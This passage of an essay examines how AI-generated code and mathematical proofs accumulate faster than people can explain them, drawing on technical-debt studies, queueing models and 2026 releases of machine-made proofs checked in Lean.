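A controlled experiment supports part of this account. For *The Broken Windows Theory Applies to Technical Debt*, Levén, Broman and colleagues (2022) asked 29 developers to extend existing systems, some with a lot of technical debt and some with little. They found that existing debt can strongly affect how readily developers add new debt. Because the experimenters chose the systems, this is better evidence of causation than a survey of company code would be, though the sample is small. *On the evolution and impact of architectural smells*, an industrial case study, found that design flaws such as circular dependencies tend to grow over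 time and affect more of the system. Some kinds lasted much longer than others.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is more mixed. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 302,600 sets of code changes by AI assistants in more than 6,000 public projects. Automatic checkers found 484,366 problems that these changes had introduced, about nine in ten of them flaws that make code harder to maintain. Of the problems the researchers followed, 22.7 per cent were still there in the latest version of the project, fewer than one would expect if most debt were permanent. The figure is hard to interpret because some of the changes were recent, so developers had had little time to fix them, and because a problem could also drop out of the count if somebody rewrote the code around it. The study also did not measure whether these problems cause others.

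*More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) reports that AI agents often ignore an existing function and write another that does the same thing in different code. A developer who later corrects a mistake in the original may miss the copy. Human reviewers reacted neutrally or positively to such code, so duplicates could build up without anyone objecting.

By contrast, *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Scientific Software* (2026) traced debt that programmers had acknowledged in code comments. Of these admissions, 52.38 per cent went no further than the comment, and only 6.36 per cent reached a pull request, in which a programmer proposes a change for others to review. The paper concludes that such spread is possible but uncommon. But the study tracked only where programmers mentioned the debt, and a fault can spread through code without anyone mentioning it.

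Paying off technical debt may also make components more dependent on one another. Sutoyo, Avgeriou and Capiluppi (2025), in *Tracing the Lifecycle of Architecture Technical Debt in Software Systems*, followed 18 design problems in open-source projects from the change that introduced each one to the change that resolved it. Over that time, the number of other classes (units of code) that relied on an affected class rose by 57.5 per cent on average, and the number that it relied on rose by 26.7 per cent. A plausible reason is that developers tidy up by moving scattered code into a shared central part. Some of the increase may reflect the projects' growth, and 18 cases is a small sample. If the pattern is general, though, a tidier system can still have more parts that depend on the same few explanations.

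Researchers have described these mechanisms in machine-learning systems better than they have measured them. Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 60 studies in *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* and concluded that many debts of this kind stay hidden and spread through tightly connected systems. They class the paper by Sculley and colleagues as a conceptual essay based on experience at Google. That essay gives good reasons to expect compounding, but no one can derive a growth rate from it.

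### Why people can build on proofs

Building on an unexplained result is much safer if the result is a verified theorem. Once mathematicians have proved A and that B follows from A, B is true, and the same holds after a hundred such steps. A machine assembled from tested parts has no such guarantee. If it needs all of its hundred parts, and each works with probability 0.99 independently of the rest, they all work with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. For the whole machine to reach 0.99, each part would need a probability of about 0.9999.

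The figure of 0.37 depends on the parts failing independently. If they always failed together, the machine would work 99 per cent of the time. If exactly one part failed on each run, with the failures spread evenly among the parts, each part would still work 99 per cent of the time but the machine would never work. So nobody can work out the reliability of the whole machine from a hundred separate test results. The tests may also have used different inputs from the ones a part receives once it is connected to the others.

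None of the four mechanisms does much harm to the correctness of machine-checked proofs. A mathematician who uses a theorem needs to know only its statement. Adding a theorem to a library cannot make an older one false, so no one needs to test theorems in pairs. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, which exposes any gap in the results it relies on. The software can recheck a proof even after everyone who worked on it has retired. The remaining risks are mainly the ones Lean's developers warn about, such as a mistaken formal statement.

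Dependence makes results harder to explain in mathematics, just as it does in a chain of models. Somebody who learns that B is true because it follows from A still has to ask why A is true. In a tall stack of machine-checked theorems that nobody understood, the top theorem would be as reliable as the bottom one but would take the most work to explain. In mathematics, then, the debt can compound without making the results less reliable, provided that someone or something has really checked the proofs. In a chain of a hundred papers, each with a 1 per cent chance of a serious error, the risk accumulates as it does in the machine with a hundred parts.

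### Two papers from October 2026

Two recent papers in number theory each build on work from an AI company, and they differ in how much of the borrowed work a proof assistant has checked.

*An Asymptotic Jensen-Pólya Criterion for GRH* (Ono, 2026) is about the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about where a function closely tied to the prime numbers equals zero. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that every polynomial in a certain infinite family has only real roots. Ono proves that, as the degree d of these polynomials grows, the share of their roots that are real approaches 100 per cent. He proves the same for a wider class of functions, and notes that the theorem does not rule out exceptions to the hypothesis.

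A reader can follow the main idea. After a change of scale, the polynomial behaves on a long interval almost like a positive quantity multiplied by a cosine whose angle advances by nearly d × π. The cosine changes sign about once for every advance of π, and the polynomial must have a root between a positive and a negative value, so it has nearly d real roots. Ono devised the general strategy, and AxiomProver, an AI system from the company Axiom Math, did the detailed calculations and wrote the formal proof in Lean.

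Part of that formal proof was copied and adapted from a proof in the AI company Anthropic's repository on Fermat's Last Theorem. AxiomProver used it to construct the functions that the theorem is about. Ono did not have to trust Anthropic's proof or understand every line of it, because the copied files are part of his own project and Lean checked them along with the rest. The copying probably adds little intellectual debt, since the paper treats the basic properties of these functions as standard facts.

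Li and Zhuang (2026), in *Coprime Pairs with Equal Sum of Divisors, Assuming Smooth Shifted Primes*, start from a question by the mathematician Paul Erdős about pairs of numbers that have no common factor above 1 but whose divisors have the same sum. For example, the divisors of 14 (1, 2, 7 and 14) and the divisors of 15 (1, 3, 5 and 15) both add up to 24. Erdős asked whether the number of such pairs below x grows almost as fast as x². Earlier mathematicians had proved that for large x there are more than x to the power 1.4.

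Their argument has two steps. The first shows that if there are enough primes p for which p + 1 has only small prime factors, then there are enough pairs. When several different primes of this kind are multiplied together, the divisors of the result add up to the product of the numbers p + 1, which also has only small prime factors. For example, the divisors of 2 × 7 add up to (2 + 1) × (7 + 1) = 24, and those of 3 × 5 add up to (3 + 1) × (5 + 1) = 24. There are far more products of such primes than there are possible sums, so many of the products must share the same sum. Removing any common factors then gives the pairs. Lean has checked the formal version of this step. According to the acknowledgements, ChatGPT wrote that version, and no human mathematician has reviewed it.

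The second step is to show that there are enough of these primes. Here Li and Zhuang rely on an AI-generated preprint that OpenAI released in September 2026, which claims a similar result for p − 1. Li and Zhuang checked that its argument also works for p + 1 after changes to two sections. They did not independently verify the three sections that contain the main new method, which run to about 2,800 lines of source text, and no referee has reviewed the preprint. They therefore present their answer to Erdős's question as conditional on the preprint being correct.

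If the preprint is wrong, their answer loses its support, but the step that Lean checked will still hold. The formal theorem includes the missing claim about primes as an explicit assumption, so nobody can use it to answer Erdős's question without first proving that claim. Stating the dependence openly makes the theorem the opposite of an undeclared consumer. A later paper that quoted the answer without the condition would lose that protection.

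If someone checked the preprint in Lean, the risk of error would disappear, but the preprint would still need to be explained. The short argument about products explains why enough suitable primes lead to so many pairs. To learn why there are enough of those primes, a reader has to understand the preprint.

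## The argument that the backlog must grow without limit

The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, expects machine-made proofs to pile up, a problem he calls "proof indigestion". He divides the life of a proof into stages: someone generates it, someone checks it, an author writes it up readably, other mathematicians digest and accept it, and eventually the result enters the textbooks in its best form. If AI tools can soon do a reasonable share of research-level mathematics, he expects proofs to accumulate faster than people can check them, and checked proofs faster than anyone can write them up. Volunteer referees would then have too many papers to review, and mathematicians would have too many published proofs to work into a settled theory.

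Tao's claim applies only if the tools become that capable and mathematicians don't change their policies and culture in response. He doesn't claim that the backlog of explanations has no upper limit. The stronger claim that it must grow without limit requires five premises.

| Premise | What would show that it is false |
|---|---|
| 1. AI makes results arrive faster than people explain them. | Over several years, researchers in a field that uses AI heavily explain at least as many results as enter use. |
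| 2. Explaining a result takes scarce human time. | AI systems produce explanations that people can use, with very little human work on each. |
| 3. Each result needs its own explanation. | A single theory regularly explains many waiting results at once. |
| 4. Unexplained results stay in use. | A steady share of them drops out of use every year before anyone has explained them. |
| 5. The gap between arrivals and explanations does not close. | Explanations catch up, or arrivals slow down because worthwhile problems run out or institutions admit fewer results. |

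The conclusion follows from the premises about arrivals, continued use and a lasting gap alone. The other two premises are reasons to expect the gap to last, and the backlog could grow even if one of them were false. For example, machines might take over all the explaining but still explain results more slowly than they produce them.

For the backlog to grow without limit, "does not close" also has to mean that the gap stays above some fixed size, or at least shrinks very slowly. A gap of 80 results a month that shrinks by 10 per cent every month never reaches zero, but it adds only 800 results to the backlog in total (80 + 72 + 64.8 and so on).

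An unexplained result adds to the debt only once people use it, so a rise in output alone does not establish the first premise. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a study of what software practitioners write about losing understanding, quotes one of them on the "gap between output velocity and comprehension velocity". The remark is testimony that the gap exists in some teams, but does not measure its size.

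Tao gives a reason to believe that human time is scarce. He describes acceptance by the mathematical community as a slow, human process, which he thinks authors and their tools can encourage but cannot bring about alone. The time a result needs is also hard to predict. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that a short AI answer may introduce an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long one on familiar material may be easy to assess. The paper is about checking whether results are reliable, but the time needed to explain them probably varies at least as much.

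### A queue with 100 arrivals and 20 explanations a month

The argument can be tested with a simple queue, in which λ (lambda) is the arrival rate and μ (mu) is the explanation rate. All the rates used here are illustrations, not measurements. If no result drops out of use and λ is larger than μ, then:

backlog after t months = starting backlog + (λ − μ) × t

If 100 results arrive each month and researchers explain 20 of them, the backlog grows by 80 a month. Starting from zero, it reaches 960 after a year. If researchers explain results in the order they arrived, a result that arrives at the end of the first year waits four years for an explanation, and one that arrives at the end of the third year waits twelve.

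Tao's stages are several such queues in a row. Suppose 100 new proofs arrive each month, authors can write up 60, and the community can digest 20. Each month, 40 more proofs wait for an author and 40 more written-up proofs wait for readers. If AI helps authors write up all 100, the first backlog stops growing and the second grows by 80 a month. The total backlog still grows by 80 a month because the slowest stage, digestion, still handles only 20.

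The formula treats arrivals as a steady stream, but real results come in bursts and some take far longer to explain than others, so queues can form even when researchers keep up on average. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) applies the standard Pollaczek–Khinchine formula to a team that reviews AI output. Other things being equal, the average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the team's capacity that incoming work takes up. This factor is 1 when the team is half busy, 9 at 90 per cent and 99 at 99 per cent. At 100 per cent or more, waits grow without limit. Researchers with just enough capacity to match the average rate of arrivals would therefore still fall behind, and they need some spare capacity to keep waits short.

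Nobody appears to have published a queue model for explanations. The nearest is a model of review in Naito (2026), *Flow-by-Flow*, which covers institutions such as patent offices, courts and journals. Naito shows that the backlog grows without limit if submissions require more time, on average, than reviewers have, which he presents as the usual stability condition of queueing theory. He has not fitted the model to data, and he excludes fields where a mechanical check can establish correctness, which would leave out machine-checked mathematics. Review also differs from explanation in that a reviewer can dispose of a bad submission by rejecting it, while users of a result that works have no similar reason to drop it when nobody can explain it.

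### When results drop out of use

Suppose that each month a tenth of the waiting results retire, meaning that people stop using them before anyone has explained them. This retirement rate, θ (theta), is 0.1 a month. When 100 results are waiting, about 10 retire in a month, and the backlog still grows. When 800 are waiting, 80 retire, which exactly cancels the gap between arrivals and explanations. The backlog therefore levels off where

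θ × backlog = λ − μ, so backlog = (λ − μ)/θ = 80/0.1 = 800

Starting from zero, it reaches about 560 after one year and 780 after three.

This is a standard result about call centres, where some callers hang up before anyone answers. *Martingale proofs of many-server heavy-traffic limits for Markovian queues* (2007) calls the model Erlang-A or Palm and has waiting customers leave at a constant rate θ. *The Number of Overlapping Customers in Erlang-A Queues* (Ko, Pender and Xu, 2023) derives the level at which an overloaded queue of this kind settles. If μ is the combined rate of all the servers, this gives the same expression for the number waiting.

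The backlog levels off here although researchers explain no more results than before. *Fluid Models of Many-server Queues with Abandonment* (2009) gives the share of customers who leave unserved as (ρ − 1)/ρ, and credits Whitt with first stating this and related formulas. If results arrive five times as fast as researchers explain them, ρ is 5, and 80 of every 100 results go out of use without an explanation. Whether this matters depends on why people stopped using them. If a hospital replaces one unexplained model with another every year, its patients always depend on a model nobody can explain.

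The limit of 800 also holds only while the arrival rate stays constant. If arrivals and explanations both doubled, to 200 and 40 a month, and stayed there, the backlog would settle at 1,600. If both kept doubling every six months, the backlog would grow without limit, but the ratio of backlog to monthly arrivals would settle at about 3.7.

A single retirement rate is also unrealistic. People may stop using a prediction model within a few years, but a theorem can stay in use for centuries, and it is hard to remove a component that many others depend on. Suppose 30 of every 100 new results each month stay in use permanently. If researchers can explain only 20 results a month, the backlog grows by at least 10 a month forever, even if they work only on the permanent ones. If only 10 of every 100 are permanent, researchers can explain all of them and 10 others. Retirement therefore limits the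 backlog only if researchers can keep up with the results that last.

### When one theory explains many results

Suppose a machine reports, as separate results, that a number is divisible by 9 if its digits add up to a multiple of 9, that the same test works for 3, that it works for 7 when numbers are written in base eight, and that it works for 11 in base twelve. One observation explains all four results. Every power of the base leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by the number being tested, so a digit contributes the same remainder wherever it stands. In base ten, for example, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on each leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 9 or by 3.

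If researchers complete 20 explanations a month and each covers six results on average, they explain 120 results a month. If 100 new results arrive each month, the backlog shrinks by 20 a month, and a backlog of 960 disappears in four years. The backlog holds steady if each explanation covers five results on average, because 20 explanations then cover the 100 new results.

The gain depends on how long a broad theory takes to find. If a theory that covers six results takes three times as long as an explanation of one, researchers complete about seven theories a month and cover only 40 results. Tao's account of the last stage in a proof's life suggests that broader theories do take longer to find. In that stage, mathematicians restate a result in its natural generality, find the right proof instead of the first one and connect the result to its neighbours. He considers this stage the slowest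 and the most valuable. The average number of results per theory may also fall over time, since researchers are likely to notice the largest families of similar results first. If later theories cover only four results each, the backlog starts growing again by 20 a month.

Steady growth in arrivals is a more serious problem. Naito distinguishes improvements that change the level of the load from those that change how fast it grows, and shows that the first kind only delay overload. If the load grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity delays overload by 2.6 years, and permanently cutting the load by 95 per cent delays it by 11.4 years. The same reasoning applies to explanations. If arrivals double every six months and researchers continue to complete 20 theories a month, explaining six results per theory would keep up with arrivals for less than two months. Even explaining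 100 results per theory would keep up for only about 26 months.

But the number of results a theory explains can grow. The observation about remainders also explains the test for 15 in base sixteen, and would still explain it if a machine reported that test ten years from now. Each general theory can therefore reduce the number of future results that need their own explanations. The number of new results could grow very fast with little effect on the backlog if machines mostly produce variations on what people already understand. If most results resemble nothing known, each may need separate work. The premise that each result needs its own explanation therefore depends partly on what kind of results machines produce, and nobody can settle it by counting them.

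### When arrivals and explanations both grow

Suppose instead that arrivals start at 100 a month, explanations start at 20, and both double every six months. The ratio stays at five to one. Adding up the monthly gaps gives

backlog after t months ≈ 692 × (2^(t/6) − 1)

where 692 is 80 × 6 divided by the natural logarithm of 2. The backlog is about 2,080 after one year and 43,600 after three, and it has no limit. But arrivals have grown too, to 400 a month after one year and 6,400 after three. Measured in months of current arrivals, the backlog is 5.2 after one year and 6.8 after three, and it never exceeds 6.9.

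The wait for an explanation also has a limit. If researchers explain results in the order they appear, they reach a new result once the total number of explanations equals the total number of results that existed when it appeared. For results that appear after the first few years, the total number of explanations must grow about fivefold to reach that point, which takes about 14 months if it doubles every six months.

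In this case, the share of results that researchers have explained stays at one in five. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues that people will understand a smaller share of verified findings if AI output grows faster than they can absorb it. In the queue, that happens when arrivals double but explanations stay at 20 a month. After three years, researchers would have explained about 1.3 per cent of all arrivals.

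Explanations could hardly double every six months if people did all the work, because universities cannot train researchers that fast. Machine help might make it possible, but Bartolucci and Vivo set a demanding condition for such help, which is that people must spend less time reading AI drafts and correcting mistakes than they would have spent doing the work themselves. Suppose an explanation takes ten hours by hand and reading a machine's draft takes six, but three drafts in ten contain a mistake that takes another ten hours to correct. The average is then nine hours, so the researchers' capacity rises by only 11 per cent, however quickly the machine writes.

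### When a deeper backlog slows the work

In the argument so far, the size of the backlog has no effect on how fast researchers work. But if unexplained components make one another harder to explain, each explanation takes longer to find as the backlog grows, and the debt compounds. A backlog that researchers were keeping up with can then start to grow indefinitely.

Take a field in which 15 results arrive each month and researchers can explain 20 when nothing else is waiting. Suppose each waiting result adds a third of one per cent to the time an explanation takes. With 100 waiting, explanations take a third longer, and researchers complete 15 a month, exactly the number that arrive. This is a tipping point:

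explanations a month = 20/(1 + backlog/300)

If 15 results arrive each month and the backlog is 50, researchers still work faster than results arrive, and they clear the backlog in about 15 months. If a sudden wave of results raises it to 150, they complete only 13.3 a month and fall further behind. They might hardly notice at first, since the backlog takes almost four years to grow from 150 to 300. By then they complete only 10 a month, so arrivals have to fall below 10 before the backlog shrinks, even though the field could once handle 15 easily.

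Hospitals have a similar problem. *The snowball effect of customer slowdown in critical many-server systems* (Selen, Adan and colleagues, 2015) cites evidence that patients who wait more than six hours for an intensive care bed stay a day longer on average than others. A longer stay delays the next patients, who may then need longer stays too. In one illustrative calculation with 15 beds, the average number of patients present or waiting is about 11 if delay has no effect on length of stay, and 34.5 if it does.

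Selen and colleagues also show that, despite the snowball effect, their queue remains stable as long as the beds could handle all arrivals even if every patient needed the longer stay. In the example with 15 results a month, the explanation rate keeps falling towards zero as the backlog deepens, so nothing stops the growth. If that rate never fell below 16 a month, the backlog would eventually drain from any starting point. Whether the debt can grow without limit therefore depends on how far researchers can slow down. No published evidence on explanations appears to answer this.

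Retirement can also stop the growth. If 10 per cent of the waiting results retired each month, the backlog in this example would always drain. If only 1 per cent retired, a backlog below about 140 would disappear, while a larger one would move towards roughly 1,060 and stay there. Selen and colleagues likewise find that a queue can alternate between two levels when delayed patients overload it and some of those waiting give up. In a related problem, a computer system can stay overloaded long after the event that overloaded it. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) finds that slower processing or more arrivals can cause this.

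*Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) models a debt that compounds. The debt is work that people could not reproduce, verify or correct without AI, rather than unexplained results. Each period it grows by a fixed percentage, new debt is added and deliberate practice reduces it. People can no longer catch up once new debt and compounding together exceed the most that practice can remove. Applied to unexplained results, with 15 new ones a month, at most 20 explained and 5 per cent monthly compounding, this happens when the backlog exceeds 100, because compounding then adds more than the 5 extra results that people could explain each month. Meng assumes that the debt compounds and that it does so faster than skills decay. Her paper, which she labels preliminary, works out what would follow from compounding and is not evidence that it occurs.

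The people who explain results may also offer less of their time. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, models a journal whose editor cannot observe quality directly and judges submissions partly by their scope. As AI makes ambitious-looking papers easier to produce, weaker researchers can imitate stronger ones more easily. Reviewers then expect to establish less of value per hour, so they offer fewer hours. Beyond a certain point, making papers easier to produce stops increasing verified knowledge and may reduce it, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions. If the editor could observe quality, the same progress in AI would not reduce verified knowledge or the supply of reviewers.

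Achim's mechanism gives a reason why μ might fall as λ rises. It is not strictly compounding, because it starts from the ease of production rather than the size of the backlog. The data he cites are less clear than the model. In a major submission system, the share of review invitations accepted fell from 43 per cent in 2018 to 22 per cent in 2024. But the number of invitations more than doubled over eight years, so the number of acceptances may hardly have changed.

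Overloaded researchers may instead lower their standards. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, reviewers weigh the benefit of checking a draft against the delay to everything else. In one illustration, a reviewer at first checks every draft with more than about an 11 per cent chance of error. When risky drafts become more common and the queue gets busier, the reviewer checks only those above about 33 per cent. Researchers could similarly start accepting explanations too thin to let anyone predict failures, which would shrink the recorded backlog without reducing the debt.

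### Unlimited count, unlimited wait and unlimited risk

The claim that the backlog grows without limit is about the number of unexplained results. People may care more about how long a result stays unexplained, or how much harm unexplained results could do. These three measures can move in different directions. The table compares four of the illustrative queues, assuming results are explained in the order they arrive.

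| Illustrative case | Backlog after three years | Wait for a result that arrives then | Limit on the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 arrivals and 20 explanations a month | 2,880 | 12 years | None |
| The same, with 10 per cent of waiting results retiring each month | About 780 | About 16 months, if it is still in use | 800 |
| Both rates double every six months | About 43,600 | About 14 months | None |
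| Only arrivals double every six months | About 53,800 | More than 220 years at the current rate | None |

The last two backlogs are similar in size, but the waits differ by a factor of nearly 200 because the rate of explanation keeps rising in only one case. Someone who knew only the counts could not tell the two cases apart. The waits also depend on the order in which researchers take up the results. They usually choose problems that interest them, so a dull result could wait forever even while the backlog shrinks.

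The risk from an unexplained result depends on how much relies on it. Suppose a field has 200 unexplained results, each of which supports 50 other products or findings, for a total of 10,000 dependents. Each month 100 new unexplained results arrive with one dependent each, and researchers explain 20 of the original results. After ten months they have explained all 200 of the originals. The backlog has grown from 200 results to 1,000, but the number of dependents has fallen from 10,000 to 1,000.

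The backlog can also shrink while more things come to depend on it. Suppose researchers reduce a backlog of minor results, each of which has one dependent, by 20 a month, while engineers attach 40 new products a month to a single component that nobody can explain. Each month, the backlog falls by 20 results, but the number of dependents rises by 20. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) makes the same point about student projects, where one opaque but critical component can create high debt even if the team understands everything else.

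The number of dependents is only a rough guide to risk, since harm also depends on how likely a result is to fail and what happens when it does. *Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax* (2026) presents a formal model of the running costs of AI agents. In the model, technical debt raises those costs, but a system with no debt still has some because the agents behave unpredictably. By analogy, explaining every component would reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

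If failures are unrelated and do not spread, the expected harm grows roughly in proportion to the number of results in use. Meng gives reasons to expect faster growth when many people rely on the same AI systems, since their errors then tend to coincide. In her model, both the chance of a crisis and its severity rise with the ratio of debt to people's unaided ability. If both were proportional to that ratio, doubling it would quadruple the expected loss. The risk could rise while the debt stayed level if people's skills declined.

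Even an unlimited number of machine-checked theorems would add very little risk of error. A hospital with one unexplained model has the smallest possible backlog, but if it uses that model to decide who gets an intensive-care bed, a failure could kill patients.

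## Mathematics in 2026: proofs arriving faster than they are read

Mathematics is the easiest field in which to test whether AI produces results faster than people explain them. AI companies release proofs on known dates, often in batches that anyone can count. Explanations are harder to count because nobody keeps a list of the theorems mathematicians have come to understand. The evidence about them is mostly companion papers, remarks by individual mathematicians, and cases where people have reused a proof's ideas.

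### A disproof that came with an explanation

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly 1 unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing has about 2n such pairs, since each point has four neighbours and each pair uses two points. A finer grid can have more. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1 + 64 and 16 + 49, so a point inside a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65. If the grid shrinks by that factor, about 8n pairs are 1 unit apart. Numbers with more prime factors of the right kind give still more pairs, but the gain grows extremely slowly as n increases. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. Specifically, for any fixed δ > 0, the number of pairs would stay below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough.

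The model found arrangements that break this limit for infinitely many values of n, and Will Sawin of Princeton has shown that δ can be 0.014. The points of a square grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems whose extra symmetries produce many more pairs at distance 1. Number theorists knew these systems well but had not expected them to matter in plane geometry.

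Outside mathematicians checked the proof and explained it in a companion paper, which OpenAI released with the announcement. In that paper Thomas Bloom, who compiled the main online list of Erdős's problems, asks whether people now understand discrete geometry better and answers with "a moderated yes". One week later, other researchers adapted the central technique and disproved another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. People outside the company evidently understood this proof almost at once, but it was a single famous result that a group of leading specialists had taken the time to explain.

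### Submissions that nobody vouches for

Less famous problems attract fewer readers. The mathematician Yang-Hui He (2026) reports in *Calabi-Yau at 50* that by September two AI systems, from Harmonic and Google DeepMind, had resolved 13 of the roughly 700 problems on Bloom's list. People have also submitted dozens of AI-generated proofs to the site. Tao thinks many are probably correct, but for a substantial number, no expert has volunteered to check the proof and vouch for it. In several cases the submitters said they were not qualified to judge the proof. Tao does not say how many submissions are still unread, and nobody else appears to have published a count.

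Lean can do only part of this work for experts. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Solvers to Research* that the formal statement may be mistaken, and that a proof may pass every check and still add nothing new. Somebody who knows the field has to compare the formal statement with what Erdős asked and search for earlier solutions.

### Why the stages have come apart

Tao traces the problem to a change in how mathematicians' goals relate. They want to solve problems, but also to build theories, train successors and understand the world, and progress on one goal used to bring progress on the others. Someone who spent two years finding a proof by hand had usually checked most of it along the way, could write it up and could answer a colleague's questions about it. The number of solved problems was therefore a usable measure of progress on the other goals. AI has made finding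 proofs faster and, with the help of proof assistants, checking them faster too, but other mathematicians still absorb them at a human pace.

Tao expects trouble if people keep judging mathematics by the number of solved problems. He cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. He thinks AI is especially likely to cause this, because generative systems are good at producing work that looks satisfactory and companies profit from achievements they can advertise.

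Better automatic writing may not close the gap. Tao finds that AI-written proofs often dwell on trivial steps and pass quickly over the new idea. Even a well-written proof can be too smooth, without the signs of struggle that human authors tend to leave. An apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma shows readers where to slow down. Human authors can also tell colleagues about their false starts, whereas current AI tools reveal little about how they reached a proof.

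Tao's essay gives no figures for the speed of each stage, and he says that some of the strain predates modern AI, since papers were already becoming longer and more numerous and referees were already overworked. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) gives an example from his own field. He worked on the proof that certain black holes are stable, which takes up well over two thousand pages of technical papers, and he can think of no more important goal than a shorter proof that reveals the essential mechanisms. People can evidently produce proofs faster than they absorb them without help from machines.

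### Ten problems at a time

Tao cites one controlled test, the First Proof project. Each round has ten research-level problems from working mathematicians in different fields. The contributors know the solutions but have never posted them online, so an AI system cannot look them up. The first round was in February, and entrants had a week to run their models, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). OpenAI tried all ten problems and acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it is hard to establish whether solutions to such problems are correct without expert review.

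In the second round, the organisers tested four AI systems, using models publicly available on 28 May. Experts refereed the solutions for correctness and writing quality. For seven of the ten problems, the referees judged at least one system's solution essentially flawless or in need of only minor revision. Each problem cost tens to hundreds of dollars in computing.

The seven successes are the combined total for the four systems, so someone who used only one of them might have solved fewer. The passing grades also covered exposition, which is evidence that AI systems can sometimes write up a research-level proof well enough for an expert. However, the expert was the problem's contributor and already knew a solution, an advantage nobody has with an open problem.

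The computing bill does not include the referees' time. First Proof has only ten problems per round because, as Yang-Hui He notes, checking proofs takes people a great deal of time and effort. Four systems attempting ten problems can produce up to forty solutions, and somebody has to read each one. FrontierMath, a set of hard problems from the research group Epoch AI, can have hundreds of problems because each answer is a single number that a program can check against the correct one.

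### The October release

On 1 August OpenAI published ten results that it said solved or substantially advanced long-standing open problems. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), they filled 249 pages, and each had a formal proof in Lean that a machine can recheck. OpenAI published far more results on 6 October. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes a broad range of results from an unreleased model, with Lean versions of many of the proofs.

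News reports gave different totals for the October release because they counted different things. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that OpenAI grouped its 722 manuscripts into 372 families. A family may contain a main result and its consequences, companion arguments or alternative proofs. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) worked out how many of the 372 families had complete solutions and formal proofs by 10 October. The approximate numbers in this table are calculated from their percentages.

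| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 4,000 | Problems that OpenAI gave the model |
| 722 | Manuscripts |
| 372 | Families of related results |
| About 234 | Families in which OpenAI claims a full solution |
| About 100 | Families in which it claims to have solved special cases |
| About 156 | Families with a complete Lean proof |
| 14 | Proofs that needed repairs by 10 October |
| 3 | Proofs that OpenAI had withdrawn by 10 October |
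| 10 | Proofs released with a summary of the model's attempts |

Reports such as GeekWeek's *AI przejmuje kontrolę nad królową nauk. To koniec matematyki, jaką znamy* put the number of solved problems at "over 300", which fits the roughly 335 families with a full or partial solution. Some reports give 377 results, probably a slightly different count of the families, since OpenAI keeps revising the collection.

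On 10 October, about 42 per cent of the families had a complete machine-checked proof, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The remaining 216 or so depended on human readers or on later formal proofs. Leech and colleagues regard the repairs as normal for mathematics at this level. The repairs are also a sign that somebody was checking, though there is no record of how many proofs people had read through without finding a mistake. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted said that the batch answers hundreds of open questions but has not endorsed the results, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Some weeks later, Yang-Hui He reported general agreement that the results range from work worthy of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in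 mathematics, to claims that are wrong.

OpenAI provided a manuscript for every family, but Klainerman complains that the manuscripts came with little explanation of their central new ideas or of how these build on other people's work. OpenAI promises better exposition and citations in future releases, and it plans to pay for workshops and conferences on understanding major results from AI.

Nobody has published a count of the families that an outside mathematician understands. An average result took the model the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. If a specialist needs two weeks to digest one family, which is a guess, all 372 would take one person about 14 years, or a hundred people between seven and eight weeks, provided that each of them knew the right field. Mathematicians could therefore absorb a single release of this size if enough of them put their own work aside,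 but they could not do so every month.

### Millions of lines of Lean

Formal proofs are growing faster still, but their length is a poor measure of how much remains unexplained. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, began a project to write the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Buzzard's team expected to need years, even though they took for granted the mathematics known by about the 1980s. Yang-Hui He reports that in early September 2026 Anthropic's AI system Claude completed the formalisation in eleven days, with some fourteen million lines of Lean code.

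That is about 15 lines a second. A person reading one line a second without stopping would need 162 days to read them all, and probably nobody has. Yet the work probably added little to intellectual debt. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, and number theorists have studied, taught and extended his ideas since. The formalisation gave them stronger verification of something they could already explain, at least in outline. Claude took a somewhat different route through the literature from Buzzard's team, so mathematicians may learn something from the code. Buzzard says that his own project still has work to do. Others have already reused parts of Claude's code, as AxiomProver did for Ono's paper.

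In August an internal version of Claude answered the old question of whether complex numbers can serve as coordinates on the six-dimensional sphere in a way that keeps the rules of complex calculus consistent from one region to the next. Its answer was yes, and the paper runs to some 120 pages. Yang-Hui He believes that mathematicians now accept the proof as correct because Claude also translated all of it into Lean and the code passed the check. If he is right, mathematicians did not need to wait for specialists to work through the argument before accepting it.

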